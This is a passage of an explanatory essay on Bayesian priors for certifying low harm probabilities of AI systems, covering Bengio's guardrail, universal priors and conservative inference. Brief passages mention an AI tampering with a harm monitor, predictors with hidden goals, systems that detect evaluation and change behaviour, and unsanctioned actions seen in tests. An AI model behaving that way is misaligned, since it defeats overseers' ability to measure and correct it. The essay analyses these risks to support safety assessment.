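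A clean record cannot justify putting a lump of prior probability on exactly zero. Chang argues that finite data can support a claim that a probability is below some small positive value, but never that it is zero. If an assessor ends up confident that a system is perfect, her confidence depends on the weight she gave that possibility beforehand. Formal rules give different weights. Bernardo's version uses 1/2, Jeffreys's proposal with k = 1/4 uses 1/4, and the Jeffreys prior uses none.

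Experience with formal proofs could provide some of the evidence for that weight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that methods for finding faults or proving their absence mainly provide evidence about the probability of perfection, not about any particular failure rate. They complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. An assessor could use such data to estimate the weight, at least for systems similar to those in the data.

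## Priors over whole world models

So far the unknown has been a single number, θ, but the kind of certificate Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs a prior over whole theories of the world. In these theories, the probability of harm depends on the situation and the proposed action. Two theories can make the same predictions for all 10,000 past demands and completely different predictions for the next one.

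In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked whether enough computing power could help people design a provably safe AI. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues gave a partial answer, proposing a guardrail that rejects an AI system's planned action if harm is too probable. The guardrail starts with a prior over a countable set of theories and updates it by Bayes's rule. Because nobody knows which theory is true, they aim for an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

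They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. If the guardrail instead adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the danger. However, a large enough committee will always include somebody who predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to consider how plausible each member's theory is, which depends partly on the prior.

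### The most alarming plausible theory

Suppose first that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. The guardrail looks for the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

where D is the data, x is the situation together with the proposed action, and H is harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, harm is at least as probable under this cautious theory as under the true one. The proof assumes that the true theory has some prior weight and that no two theories are identical.

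With enough independent observations, the true theory ends up with the largest posterior weight. The cautious theory's weight is therefore no larger than the true theory's, but its weight multiplied by its harm probability is at least as high, so its harm probability must also be at least as high.

For example, θ is one in ten million under the safe theory introduced at the start and one in ten thousand under the risky one. The risky theory's harm probability is a thousand times higher, so it remains the cautious choice until the safe theory's posterior weight is a thousand times the risky theory's.

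| Prior weight on the safe theory | Harmless demands before the bound falls to 0.1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 115,000 |
| 0.50 | 69,000 |
| 0.99 | 23,000 |

This rule is stricter than averaging. The safe theory needs a prior weight of about 99.7% to pass after 10,000 demands, compared with 97.6% under averaging.

However, the theorem concerns only what happens eventually and does not establish how much data is enough. An assessor who starts with 99.8% on the safe theory will report a bound of 0.1 in a million after 10,000 harmless demands. If the system is risky, it has a 37% probability of producing that record, and the reported bound is then a thousand times too low.

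### The weight of the true theory

Independence is unrealistic for an AI system whose actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, which allows the data to change over time and holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts from the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior weight never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a stock whose expected price never rises. Such a stock has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its present price, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that level. Likewise, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

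The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α is 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first two. It uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept, and the guarantee holds if

α < δ × P(true theory)

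where P(true theory) is the prior weight. An assessor who chose the prior knows the weight of every theory, but she does not know which weight belongs to the true one. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, this doesn't matter, and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With unequal weights, she has to guess how improbable the truth seemed before anyone collected data. If its prior weight was one in a billion, α must be below 5 in 100 billion.

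She could avoid the guess by giving each theory its own cut-off, equal to δ times its prior weight, and the true theory would still survive with probability at least 1 − δ. But a theory would then drop out only if it made the data much less probable than the theories did on average. A theory on which the system is harmless for exactly 10,000 demands and then certain to cause harm on the next one fits the clean record perfectly, so it would stay in the set and push the bound up to 1. Only a low prior weight can exclude such a theory, which is why the guardrail needs the common cut-off α.

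Bengio and colleagues also show that their limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs and the true theory started with little weight, it loses about 95% of that weight, and no later data can restore it.

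### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among the ten arms of a gambling machine, known as a bandit. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and actual rewards vary around that average with a variance of 1. If any reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

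Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory. The agent starts with a uniform prior over these theories and updates it after every reward. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten.

The results are averages over 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the guardrail kept many theories and blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. Allowing more risk increased the reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1, early deaths began to reduce it. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the harm probability over the posterior.

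Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, there were many deaths when C was 0.1. If every action carries a 10% probability of explosion, an agent that acts 25 times has a 93% probability of dying. We therefore can't tell much about a system's safety from a limit on each action without knowing how many actions the system will take.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing if α is above 0.001. The measured frequency was much higher than this minimum when α was large. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. Safer arms raised the overall frequency, so an assessor who looked only at the average would miss these failures, which matter most.

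The experiment also favored the agent's uniform prior. The simulation chose the hidden list at random with equal probabilities, so the prior matched how often each theory was true. No comparable process chooses the true theory of a deployed AI system.

### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to be in the set. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it isn't, using a fair coin and an assessor who considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. Over an endless series of tosses, the posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory infinitely many times.

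Suppose that heads means harm, and that two theories with equal prior weights give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The cautious theory is the one that assigns 0.1 whenever tails lead heads by at least two. After 100 tosses this happens 46% of the time, and more tosses don't help. The guardrail then reports 0.1 as its bound on the probability of harm, although the true probability is 0.5.

With independent data, the posterior usually concentrates on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, the average over the true distribution of

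ln [P(data | true theory) / P(data | τ)]

This average covers all the data, and rare harms contribute very little to it. Suppose the true probability that a demand causes harm is one in ten thousand, and the true probability that the user asks a follow-up question is 50%. One theory is right about follow-up questions but puts the harm probability a thousand times too low. Another is right about harm but puts the follow-up probability at 52%. If the two outcomes are independent, the theories' relative entropies are about 0.0006 and 0.0008, so a long record will favour the theory that is wrong about harm.

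A set that contains the true theory may also contain a near copy that is wrong about what the data mean. Under the true theory, H occurs when the system causes harm, but under the copy it occurs when a monitor records harm. While the monitor works, both theories predict the same data, and their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. If the monitor fails, the data will favour the copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both theories in the set until then. If the true theory also counts tampering with the monitor as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

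### Shorter programs weigh more

A formal rule for this prior would have to cover an enormous range of theories without anyone listing them. The leading candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It assigns a probability to every theory that a computer could run, with higher probabilities for those with shorter programs.

To construct it, someone feeds random coin flips into a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The prior probability that the output begins with a string x is

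M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, M(x) is never less than 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x), where ρ is any theory in a very broad class and K(ρ) is the length of its shortest program. So if the true theory has a short program, the universal prior's predictions can't be much worse than the true theory's, however long the data.

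An assessor who uses this prior has to choose a universal machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. For any two such languages, there is a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same theory differ by at most c bits. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with a translator added to the front, and the translator's length does not depend on the theory.

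Adding a constant number of bits to a theory's program length changes its weight by a constant factor, which can be enormous. For example, suppose the safe and risky theories have the following program lengths in two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Program for the safe theory | 100 bits | 110 bits |
| Program for the risky theory | 110 bits | 100 bits |
| Prior odds, safe to risky | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
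| Mean harm probability after 10,000 harmless demands | 0.14 in a million | 99.7 in a million |

The relative lengths differ by 20 bits, or two and a half characters of ordinary text, so the prior odds differ by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. The system passes easily in language A and fails by a factor of a hundred in language B. The record of 10,000 harmless demands provides only 1.4 bits of evidence against the risky theory. Offsetting the 20 bits would take about 140,000 harmless demands, or about 15 million if the risky theory's harm probability were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand.

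The universal prior has a good defence as a tool for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the number of errors it makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. If that program is 20 bits longer, the limit rises by only a small multiple of 20. Those extra errors hardly matter when predicting the next letter of a text, but a certificate for severe harm cannot allow 20 errors.

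*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers several proposals for finding a natural programming language for the task, such as requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a reference machine. It finds that they only move the choice to the reference machine.

Even with a fixed language, the guardrail can be too cautious. Under the switching theory described earlier, the system is harmless for 10,000 demands and harmful on the next. Suppose this theory takes 20 bits more to specify than the simplest theory, under which harm never happens. If the true theory's program is 16 bits longer than the simplest one, a 95% guarantee requires α to be so small that the switching theory stays in the set. The bound on the probability of harm on the next demand is then 1, and the guardrail blocks the action. Sixteen bits is only two characters of text, and a realistic theory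 of an AI system would surely need more. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### Universal priors that never learn

Leike and Hutter studied how badly an unlucky choice of language can affect AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

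In Leike and Hutter's first example, the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps. The designer chooses a machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all possible scrambles, no action affects what the agent expects to observe, so every way of behaving is optimal. They call this machine unnatural because its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifetime.

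Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior is more worrying for a guardrail. It can be built around any computable way of behaving. The prior gives a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture of environments gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out 99% confident that deviating would permanently end its reward. While it conforms, both possibilities predict the same observations, so this confidence never changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent will keep conforming as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so.

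A designer would have to choose such a prior deliberately or be very unlucky. The result still matters to anyone who hopes a formal rule will exclude bad priors, because the dogmatic prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class and so qualifies as universal.

Leike and Hutter suggest that extra exploration can reduce the problem. This is harder for a guardrail than for an ordinary agent, because the actions it blocks produce no data, and exploring a severe harm means causing it.

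### LawZero's neutral prior

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is trying to turn these ideas into a working design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language by approximating a Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world. A guardrail would use this predictor to estimate the probability of specific harms and withhold any output that raised the risk too much.

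They want a broad, "epistemically neutral" prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. Neutrality here means that a hypothesis gains or loses weight only according to how well it explains a fixed set of data, whatever the consequences of deploying the predictor. This would rule out choosing a language because it lets a product pass. But languages A and B could both qualify if the people who designed them had no interest in the result.

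The design also requires at least one correct causal model in the class. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues support this by noting that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to give a correct model some weight, but the weight could still be extremely small.

Their main theorem addresses a different risk, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase this share. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by the truth, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The paper also acknowledges that a bad prior can make an honest predictor wrong. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts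 but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare also relies partly on the prior. The paper suggests that, under a broad prior, mechanisms able to sustain a difficult and harmful course of events should occupy only a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. This is plausible for harms that need elaborate planning, but it is a judgement about which mechanisms are simple, and describing the models in a different language could change it.

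### A history that fits both sides

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this dependence on language is unavoidable for catastrophes that have never happened. The post has not been peer-reviewed. It calls a probability canonical if it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. It argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike that of a large asteroid impact, for which routine observations of orbits bring everyone's estimates together.

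The argument begins with evidential screening, the claim that a year without a catastrophe is about as probable on a theory that predicts eventual disaster as on one that predicts lasting safety. Such a year therefore hardly changes the prior odds between the two theories. If the prior comes from program length, those odds depend on the programming language used to express the theories.

An average over many theories may be no more stable than a comparison of two because, according to the post, a change of language can make a whole group of theories simpler and another group more complex. For example, suppose catastrophe has a probability of 50% in one group and 1% in the other. The average is just under 50% if the language favours the first group by 10 bits, and just over 1% if it favours the second by 10 bits.

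New evidence may not settle the matter if people interpret it differently. The post describes a hypothetical AI model that discovers many unknown software vulnerabilities. People who see AI development as an approaching asteroid may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them. People who see it as risky but worthwhile surgery may lower their estimate of the risk because they expect the shock to bring regulation.

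The post separately argues that no finite stretch of history can show that humanity has lost its potential permanently, so any program that classifies simulated futures by that standard will misclassify some. A certificate can avoid this problem by defining harm as something that happens on a particular demand.

A commenter on the post objected that strong evidence is common. Inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what an approaching one would do. Similarly, an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal about AI catastrophe from what people already know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author replied that everyone accepts the mechanism in the meteor case, but people disagree about the mechanism in the AI case. No amount of thinking will show which of two theories is right if both predict everything observed so far equally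 well.

That conclusion follows, but the premise is doubtful for most real theories. A theory that AI systems tend to become deceptive also predicts how they behave in tests, how often they exceed their instructions, and what researchers find when they examine them. The ten unsanctioned actions AISI recorded in 122 test runs are evidence of this kind. Screening holds exactly for theories built to make the same predictions about the past but different ones about the future, such as the one in which harm begins on demand 10,001. It holds only approximately for theories with different constant harm rates. In the running case, the likelihood ratio is 2.7 and would keep growing with a longer record.

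The claim about language is weaker still. Nobody has written either group of theories as a program, so the post has no measured lengths to compare. It infers a large shift in the odds from the length of the program needed to translate between very different frameworks, but the invariance theorem gives only an upper limit on that shift. If a change of language adds 500 bits to both the alarming and the reassuring theories, their relative weights stay the same. The post proves that the two probabilities will differ widely if the languages favour opposite groups and the evidence is weak, but not that actual frameworks do this.

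The post models the gap between two camps that dispute the evidence as a random walk, so the time the gap takes to close depends on how often an observation widens it rather than narrows it. If each observation moves the gap by one bit and 40% of them widen it, a 20-bit gap takes about 100 observations to close on average. At 49% it takes about 1,000, and at 50% or more the expected time is infinite. The post gives no estimate of this percentage for AI.

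### Agreed precursors

The post's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way its occurrence should move their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Another, from public health, is sustained transmission of a new virus between people, which must precede a pandemic. If the camps' theories predict different rates for the precursor, how often it happens can favor one theory over another even if no catastrophe has occurred.

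The gain can be very large. Suppose both camps accept that every harm requires a precursor, and that there are 100 precursors for each harm. The risky theory then predicts a precursor on one demand in 100, and the safe theory on one in 100,000. If 10,000 demands pass without a precursor, the odds in favour of the safe theory grow by a factor of about 4 × 10⁴³, or 145 bits. About 1,400 such demands would cancel the 20-bit difference between languages A and B.

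Nearly all of this gain comes from the agreed ratio of 100 to 1. If the camps agree only that harm requires a precursor, the absence of precursors in the record again gives a 95% confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000 on their probability. Harm can be no more frequent than its precursor, so this bound also applies to harm, but the absence of harm already gave the same bound. To reach one in a million, an assessor needs to know how often a precursor leads to harm, which cannot be estimated from a record with no precursors.

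For some systems, engineers could estimate the ratio by deliberately triggering precursors in a controlled setting and observing how often the safeguards fail. They would also have to show that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A clean test record would be equally consistent with a safe system and with a dangerous one that avoids precursors during tests, so the camps would need to agree beforehand on how to distinguish the two.

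## Sets of priors and agreed default priors

Every formal rule leaves the assessor a choice that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the parameterization, the list of cases, the test plan or the programming language. Some statisticians have therefore stopped looking for a single correct prior. An assessor can work with all the priors she finds defensible and report how much the results vary. Alternatively, the people affected can agree on one prior and apply it to every system.

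### Reporting a range

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an assessor uses instead of a single one. In robust Bayesian analysis, she applies Bayes's rule to each prior in the set and reports the lowest and highest results. With the uniform, Jeffreys and log-uniform priors, for example, the mean harm probability after 10,000 demands without harm ranges from 5.6 to 100 in a million. She reports both ends because either one alone would hide how much the estimate still depends on the prior.

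The assessor might include every possible prior to keep her opinion out entirely, but then she would learn almost nothing. For each value of θ, the set contains a prior that gives that value all the weight, and Bayes's rule never changes such a prior. A harmless record rules out only θ = 1, so the mean harm probability could still be anything from 0 to almost 1.

Excluding completely dogmatic priors doesn't help. Suppose a prior gives θ = 1/2 all but 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ of its weight and puts the rest near zero. The record of 10,000 harmless demands shifts the odds against 1/2 by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰, which still leaves 1/2 with nearly all the weight. The assessor therefore has to decide how resistant to evidence a prior can be before she excludes it.

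The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model sets this limit with a single number, s. The model contains every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t can be any number between 0 and 1. The prior mean of θ is t, and s works like the number of imaginary demands behind it. After h harms in n demands, the posterior mean is

(h + st) / (n + s)

If h is zero, letting t vary gives a range from 0 to s/(n + s).

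| s | Highest mean after 10,000 harmless demands | Harmless demands needed to lower it to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 in a million | 1 million |
| 2 | 200 in a million | 2 million |

The assessor can't determine from the record which s to use. Statisticians usually choose 1 or 2. The set for s = 1 includes the Jeffreys prior, and the set for s = 2 includes the uniform prior.

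Under this model, unlike under several formal rules, a developer gains nothing by splitting the harmless outcomes into more categories. Suppose the developer splits them into 99 categories, and the assessor lets the prior shares of all 100 categories take any positive values that add up to one. The highest mean for harm is still s/(n + s).

The range is much less useful for the claim that the certificate makes. With s = 1, the credence that θ is below one in a million can lie anywhere between 1% and 100% after 10,000 harmless demands. James Berger, one of the statisticians who developed reference priors, describes this as a common difficulty. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, calls the arguments for robust analysis compelling, but reports that it has not caught on. The sets that are easy to work with tend to give ranges too wide to use, and removing the unreasonable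 priors makes the calculations hard. (Williamson also starts from a set, but picks its most equivocal member to limit the worst expected loss.)

### The worst case under a partial prior

A regulator who only has to accept or reject a system may need just the bad end of the range. This is the idea of conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, contrast with robust analysis. A robust analysis measures how far apart the results are, while a conservative one asks whether the worst of them is still acceptable. The assessor divides the range of θ into intervals and states her prior credence in each. Her credal set then contains every prior that agrees with those statements. (Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also looks for the worst case, but among theories that keep enough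 posterior weight.)

Suppose that before the test she asserts only a 90% credence that θ is at most one in a million. After 10,000 harmless demands, she wants to know the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives to another 10,000 harmless demands. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior puts all the weight of each interval at a single point. Here the 90% goes to one in a million, the most dangerous value in its interval, and the other 10% goes to some higher value z. The probability is then

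(0.9A² + 0.1B²) / (0.9A + 0.1B)

where A is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 0.99, and B is (1 − z)^10,000.

The probability is lowest, at 0.96, when z is about 73 in a million. The clean record would already have ruled out a very large z, and a z just above the limit would add little risk over the next 10,000 demands. If the assessor asserts a credence of only 50%, this minimum falls to 0.82.

Both figures are better than the 0.5 from the uniform prior, but only because the assessor gives values of θ within the limit far more credence than that prior does.

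Salako and Muhammad warn that such conservatism is relative. The worst prior depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding formula for the mean harm probability. The worst prior for that mean puts the doubtful 10% in a different place.

| Claim after 10,000 harmless demands | Worst case with 90% asserted | Worst case with 50% asserted | Value of θ that gets the doubtful 10% |
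|---|---|---|---|
| The next 10,000 demands will be harmless | 96% | 82% | 73 in a million |
| Mean harm probability on the next demand | 4.9 in a million | 29 in a million | 105 in a million |
| θ is at most one in a million | 90% | 50% | Just above one in a million |

The last row is the certificate's own claim, and the record doesn't change its worst-case credence, which would stay at 90% even after a billion harmless demands. This is because the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% so close to the limit that this 10% predicts harmless demands just as well as the other 90% does.

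To bring the worst-case mean within the limit, the assessor has to assert something stronger than the limit, such as a credence of about 97.6% that θ is at most one in ten million. The "safe" theory in the first two-theory example needed the same weight, because the "risky" theory there, at one in ten thousand, happens to be almost the worst possible alternative for a record of 10,000 demands.

Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much more evidence is needed when an assessor specifies only part of a prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 harmless demands are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will be harmless. They then kept only the weight that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the probability of harm per demand (up to one in a million, from there to one in ten thousand, and above that). In the worst case consistent with those weights, the same claim needs 46,861 harmless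 demands, about ten times as many. An assessor who specifies more intervals gets closer to the original figure, but has to justify more credences.

If one of the 10,000 demands had caused harm, the assessor who asserted only the 90% would get a worst-case probability of zero that the next 10,000 would be harmless. The worst prior would now put the 90% on θ = 0, which the harm has ruled out, and the other 10% close to θ = 1. No number of later harmless demands would raise the probability. Salako and Muhammad do not think this is too conservative, because the assessor has offered no evidence about how bad an unsafe system might be. To get a result above zero, she must state her credence in at least three ranges of θ and have grounds to think that the system is very safe but not perfect.

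Conservative inference reduces the prior to one or a few stated credences that other people can examine, but those credences still need support. Littlewood and colleagues mention a claim of 90% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, based on strict compliance with an industrial safety standard, though they say they don't endorse the argument. The certificate would require an argument for a limit a hundred times lower.

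### When a new version replaces an old one

Developers often replace an AI system with a version they believe is better, and might want to rely on the old version's record. Regulators in other fields accept arguments of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues cite the US process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a French rule that changes to a railway must leave it at least as safe as before.

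Suppose everyone knows that the old version's harm probability was exactly one in a million, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version's mean harm probability before testing is about 1%, because her remaining 1% of credence could all be on the new version always causing harm.

More surprisingly, Littlewood and colleagues conclude that an assessor who is certain of the improvement can be too optimistic if she uses her credences about the old version as the prior for the new one, even though this seems cautious. Suppose she gives the old version a 90% credence of having a θ of one in ten million and a 10% credence of one in a hundred. With this prior, 10,000 harmless demands rule out the higher value, and the mean falls to one in ten million.

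Now suppose the improvement reduces the higher value to one in ten thousand. A system with that harm probability survives the test 37% of the time, so the mean after the same record is 4.0 in a million. The new version is at least as safe in every case, but a clean record gives less assurance about it because the test no longer reliably exposes the bad case.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's proposal for AI risk also replaces the single probability, but with two measures of evidence, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For his die with one star and two blanks visible, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The two values differ because we don't know what is on the three hidden sides.

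Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He gets a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A probability of 0.25 could therefore come from certainties of 0.25 and 0.75 with no ignorance, or from certainties of 0.001 and 0.003 with almost total ignorance. The "skeptics" and the "concerned" group, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could be equally certain that a catastrophe will happen and disagree only about the evidence against it. Asking experts for both certainties instead of a single probability would show whether they do.

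The conversion works badly for a harm that has never happened. An assessor who has no evidence for harm and very weak evidence against it gets a probability of zero, no matter how little she knows.

Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and shows how the combined estimate depends on what the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80%.

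| Treatment of the experts | Method of combination | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
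| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule differ in how they handle conflict. Conflict is the weight on impossible combinations, where one expert is right that there will be a catastrophe and the other is right that there won't. Dempster's rule discards this weight and scales up the rest, whereas Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, is for experts who have judged the same evidence.

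Under Lohn's proposal, experts still have to judge the strength of the evidence, and the analyst has to judge how reliable and independent the experts are and choose a rule. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at estimating belief and plausibility than at estimating probability. The proposal can achieve his main aim of communicating uncertainty more clearly, but it doesn't remove opinion from a certificate.

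### A prior by public agreement

Berger believes that for many well-defined problems, statisticians can find the best way to communicate uncertainty, often with a reference prior. Where they can't, he recommends that the statistical community formally agree on default priors. He does not think statisticians can find one fully coherent objective method for learning from data, which is the goal he attributes to Jeffreys and Jaynes.

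Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman described this position in their 1996 review of formal rules for choosing priors. On one interpretation, a formal prior represents ignorance. On the other, no prior uniquely represents ignorance, and people adopt one by public agreement, as they adopt units of length and weight, and use it as a default when they don't know enough to choose another.

A default prior, like a unit of measurement, can be a useful convention without being true. But changing the prior can change whether a system passes, while switching from metres to feet doesn't change the length of a bridge. When testing finds no failures, the uniform prior requires about one and a half times as much testing as the Jeffreys prior. A committee that chooses between these defaults is therefore also deciding how much testing developers must do, and should consider what testing costs and how bad the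 harm would be.

Berger argues for conventions partly on institutional grounds. In drug trials, most of the scientists work for the company that wants approval, so regulators prefer methods that leave out those scientists' opinions. He says that regulators value the appearance of objectivity, and that statisticians should keep the word "objective" partly because no alternative is as persuasive to outsiders.

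Berger also argues that these priors perform well. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease, when the disease's frequency and the test's error rates were uncertain. Berger suggested giving each of the three unknowns a Jeffreys prior, and Mossman could do the calculation in a spreadsheet. In simulations with only 20 observations for each unknown, the 95% intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time, and the standard alternatives were usually further from that target. But the unknown probabilities in those simulations were between 10% and 90%. For harms so rare that the record contains none, the coverage of the 95% Jeffreys limit can fall to 85%.

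Another of Berger's examples is closer to the problem of missing data. He worked on a statistical model of vehicle fuel economy that the car industry needed for a dispute over regulation. The model had about 3,000 unknowns. The team used objective priors for those with data, including the most politically contentious unknowns. For the ones with effectively no data, they asked engineers for priors, and different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. So one of the leading advocates of objective priors relied on expert opinion where data was missing, and found the kind of disagreement that a certificate is supposed to avoid.

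### The subjectivist replies

The journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's case in 2006 together with an opposing paper and several comments. In the opposing paper, *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein (2006) argued that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems and has an essential role in science. In his reply to the discussion, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) called Berger's overview excellent but said the advantages of the objective approach were matters of convenience, since it simplifies the statistician's hard job.

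Others objected to the name "objective" and to what it promises. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted that his language was deliberately inflammatory. He worried that people would grossly overstate the role of weakly informative priors. Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, called the search for the objective prior fruitless and pointed out that the likelihood is subjective too. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, accepted that spread-out priors sometimes lead to well-calibrated predictions, but only if the analyst has judged correctly how past observations relate to the unknown.

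Berger answered the charge of incoherence by pointing out that a complete subjective prior would require infinitely many precise judgements. In practice, an expert supplies a few and the statistician fills in the rest with a convenient formula. Suppose an expert has three hours. If the statistician asks about five unknowns, the prior for one of them will almost certainly differ from the prior they would get by spending all three hours on it. Two assessors who divide the same expert's time differently could therefore certify different harm probabilities.

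The two camps were closer than this suggests. In his *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) warned that he was defending a more extreme position than he perhaps believed, and said he disagreed with little in Goldstein's paper. Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, observed that Berger considers subjective analysis indispensable. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data.

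Kass is probably right about most data, and in those cases a default prior is mainly a convenience. The certificate is an exception because the result depends heavily on the prior when the record contains no harms. Goldstein's approach would let an assessor use what engineers know about the system, which might be more informative than 10,000 harmless demands. A regulator who distrusts the applicant's engineers still has reason to prefer Berger's approach.

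### Default priors in nuclear risk guidance

Nuclear regulation in the United States has had such conventions for decades. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives guidance on estimating how often components fail and accidents begin. Idaho National Laboratory's web page *Other Documents*, last updated in 2024, still lists the handbook among the methods behind current updates on nuclear operating experience.

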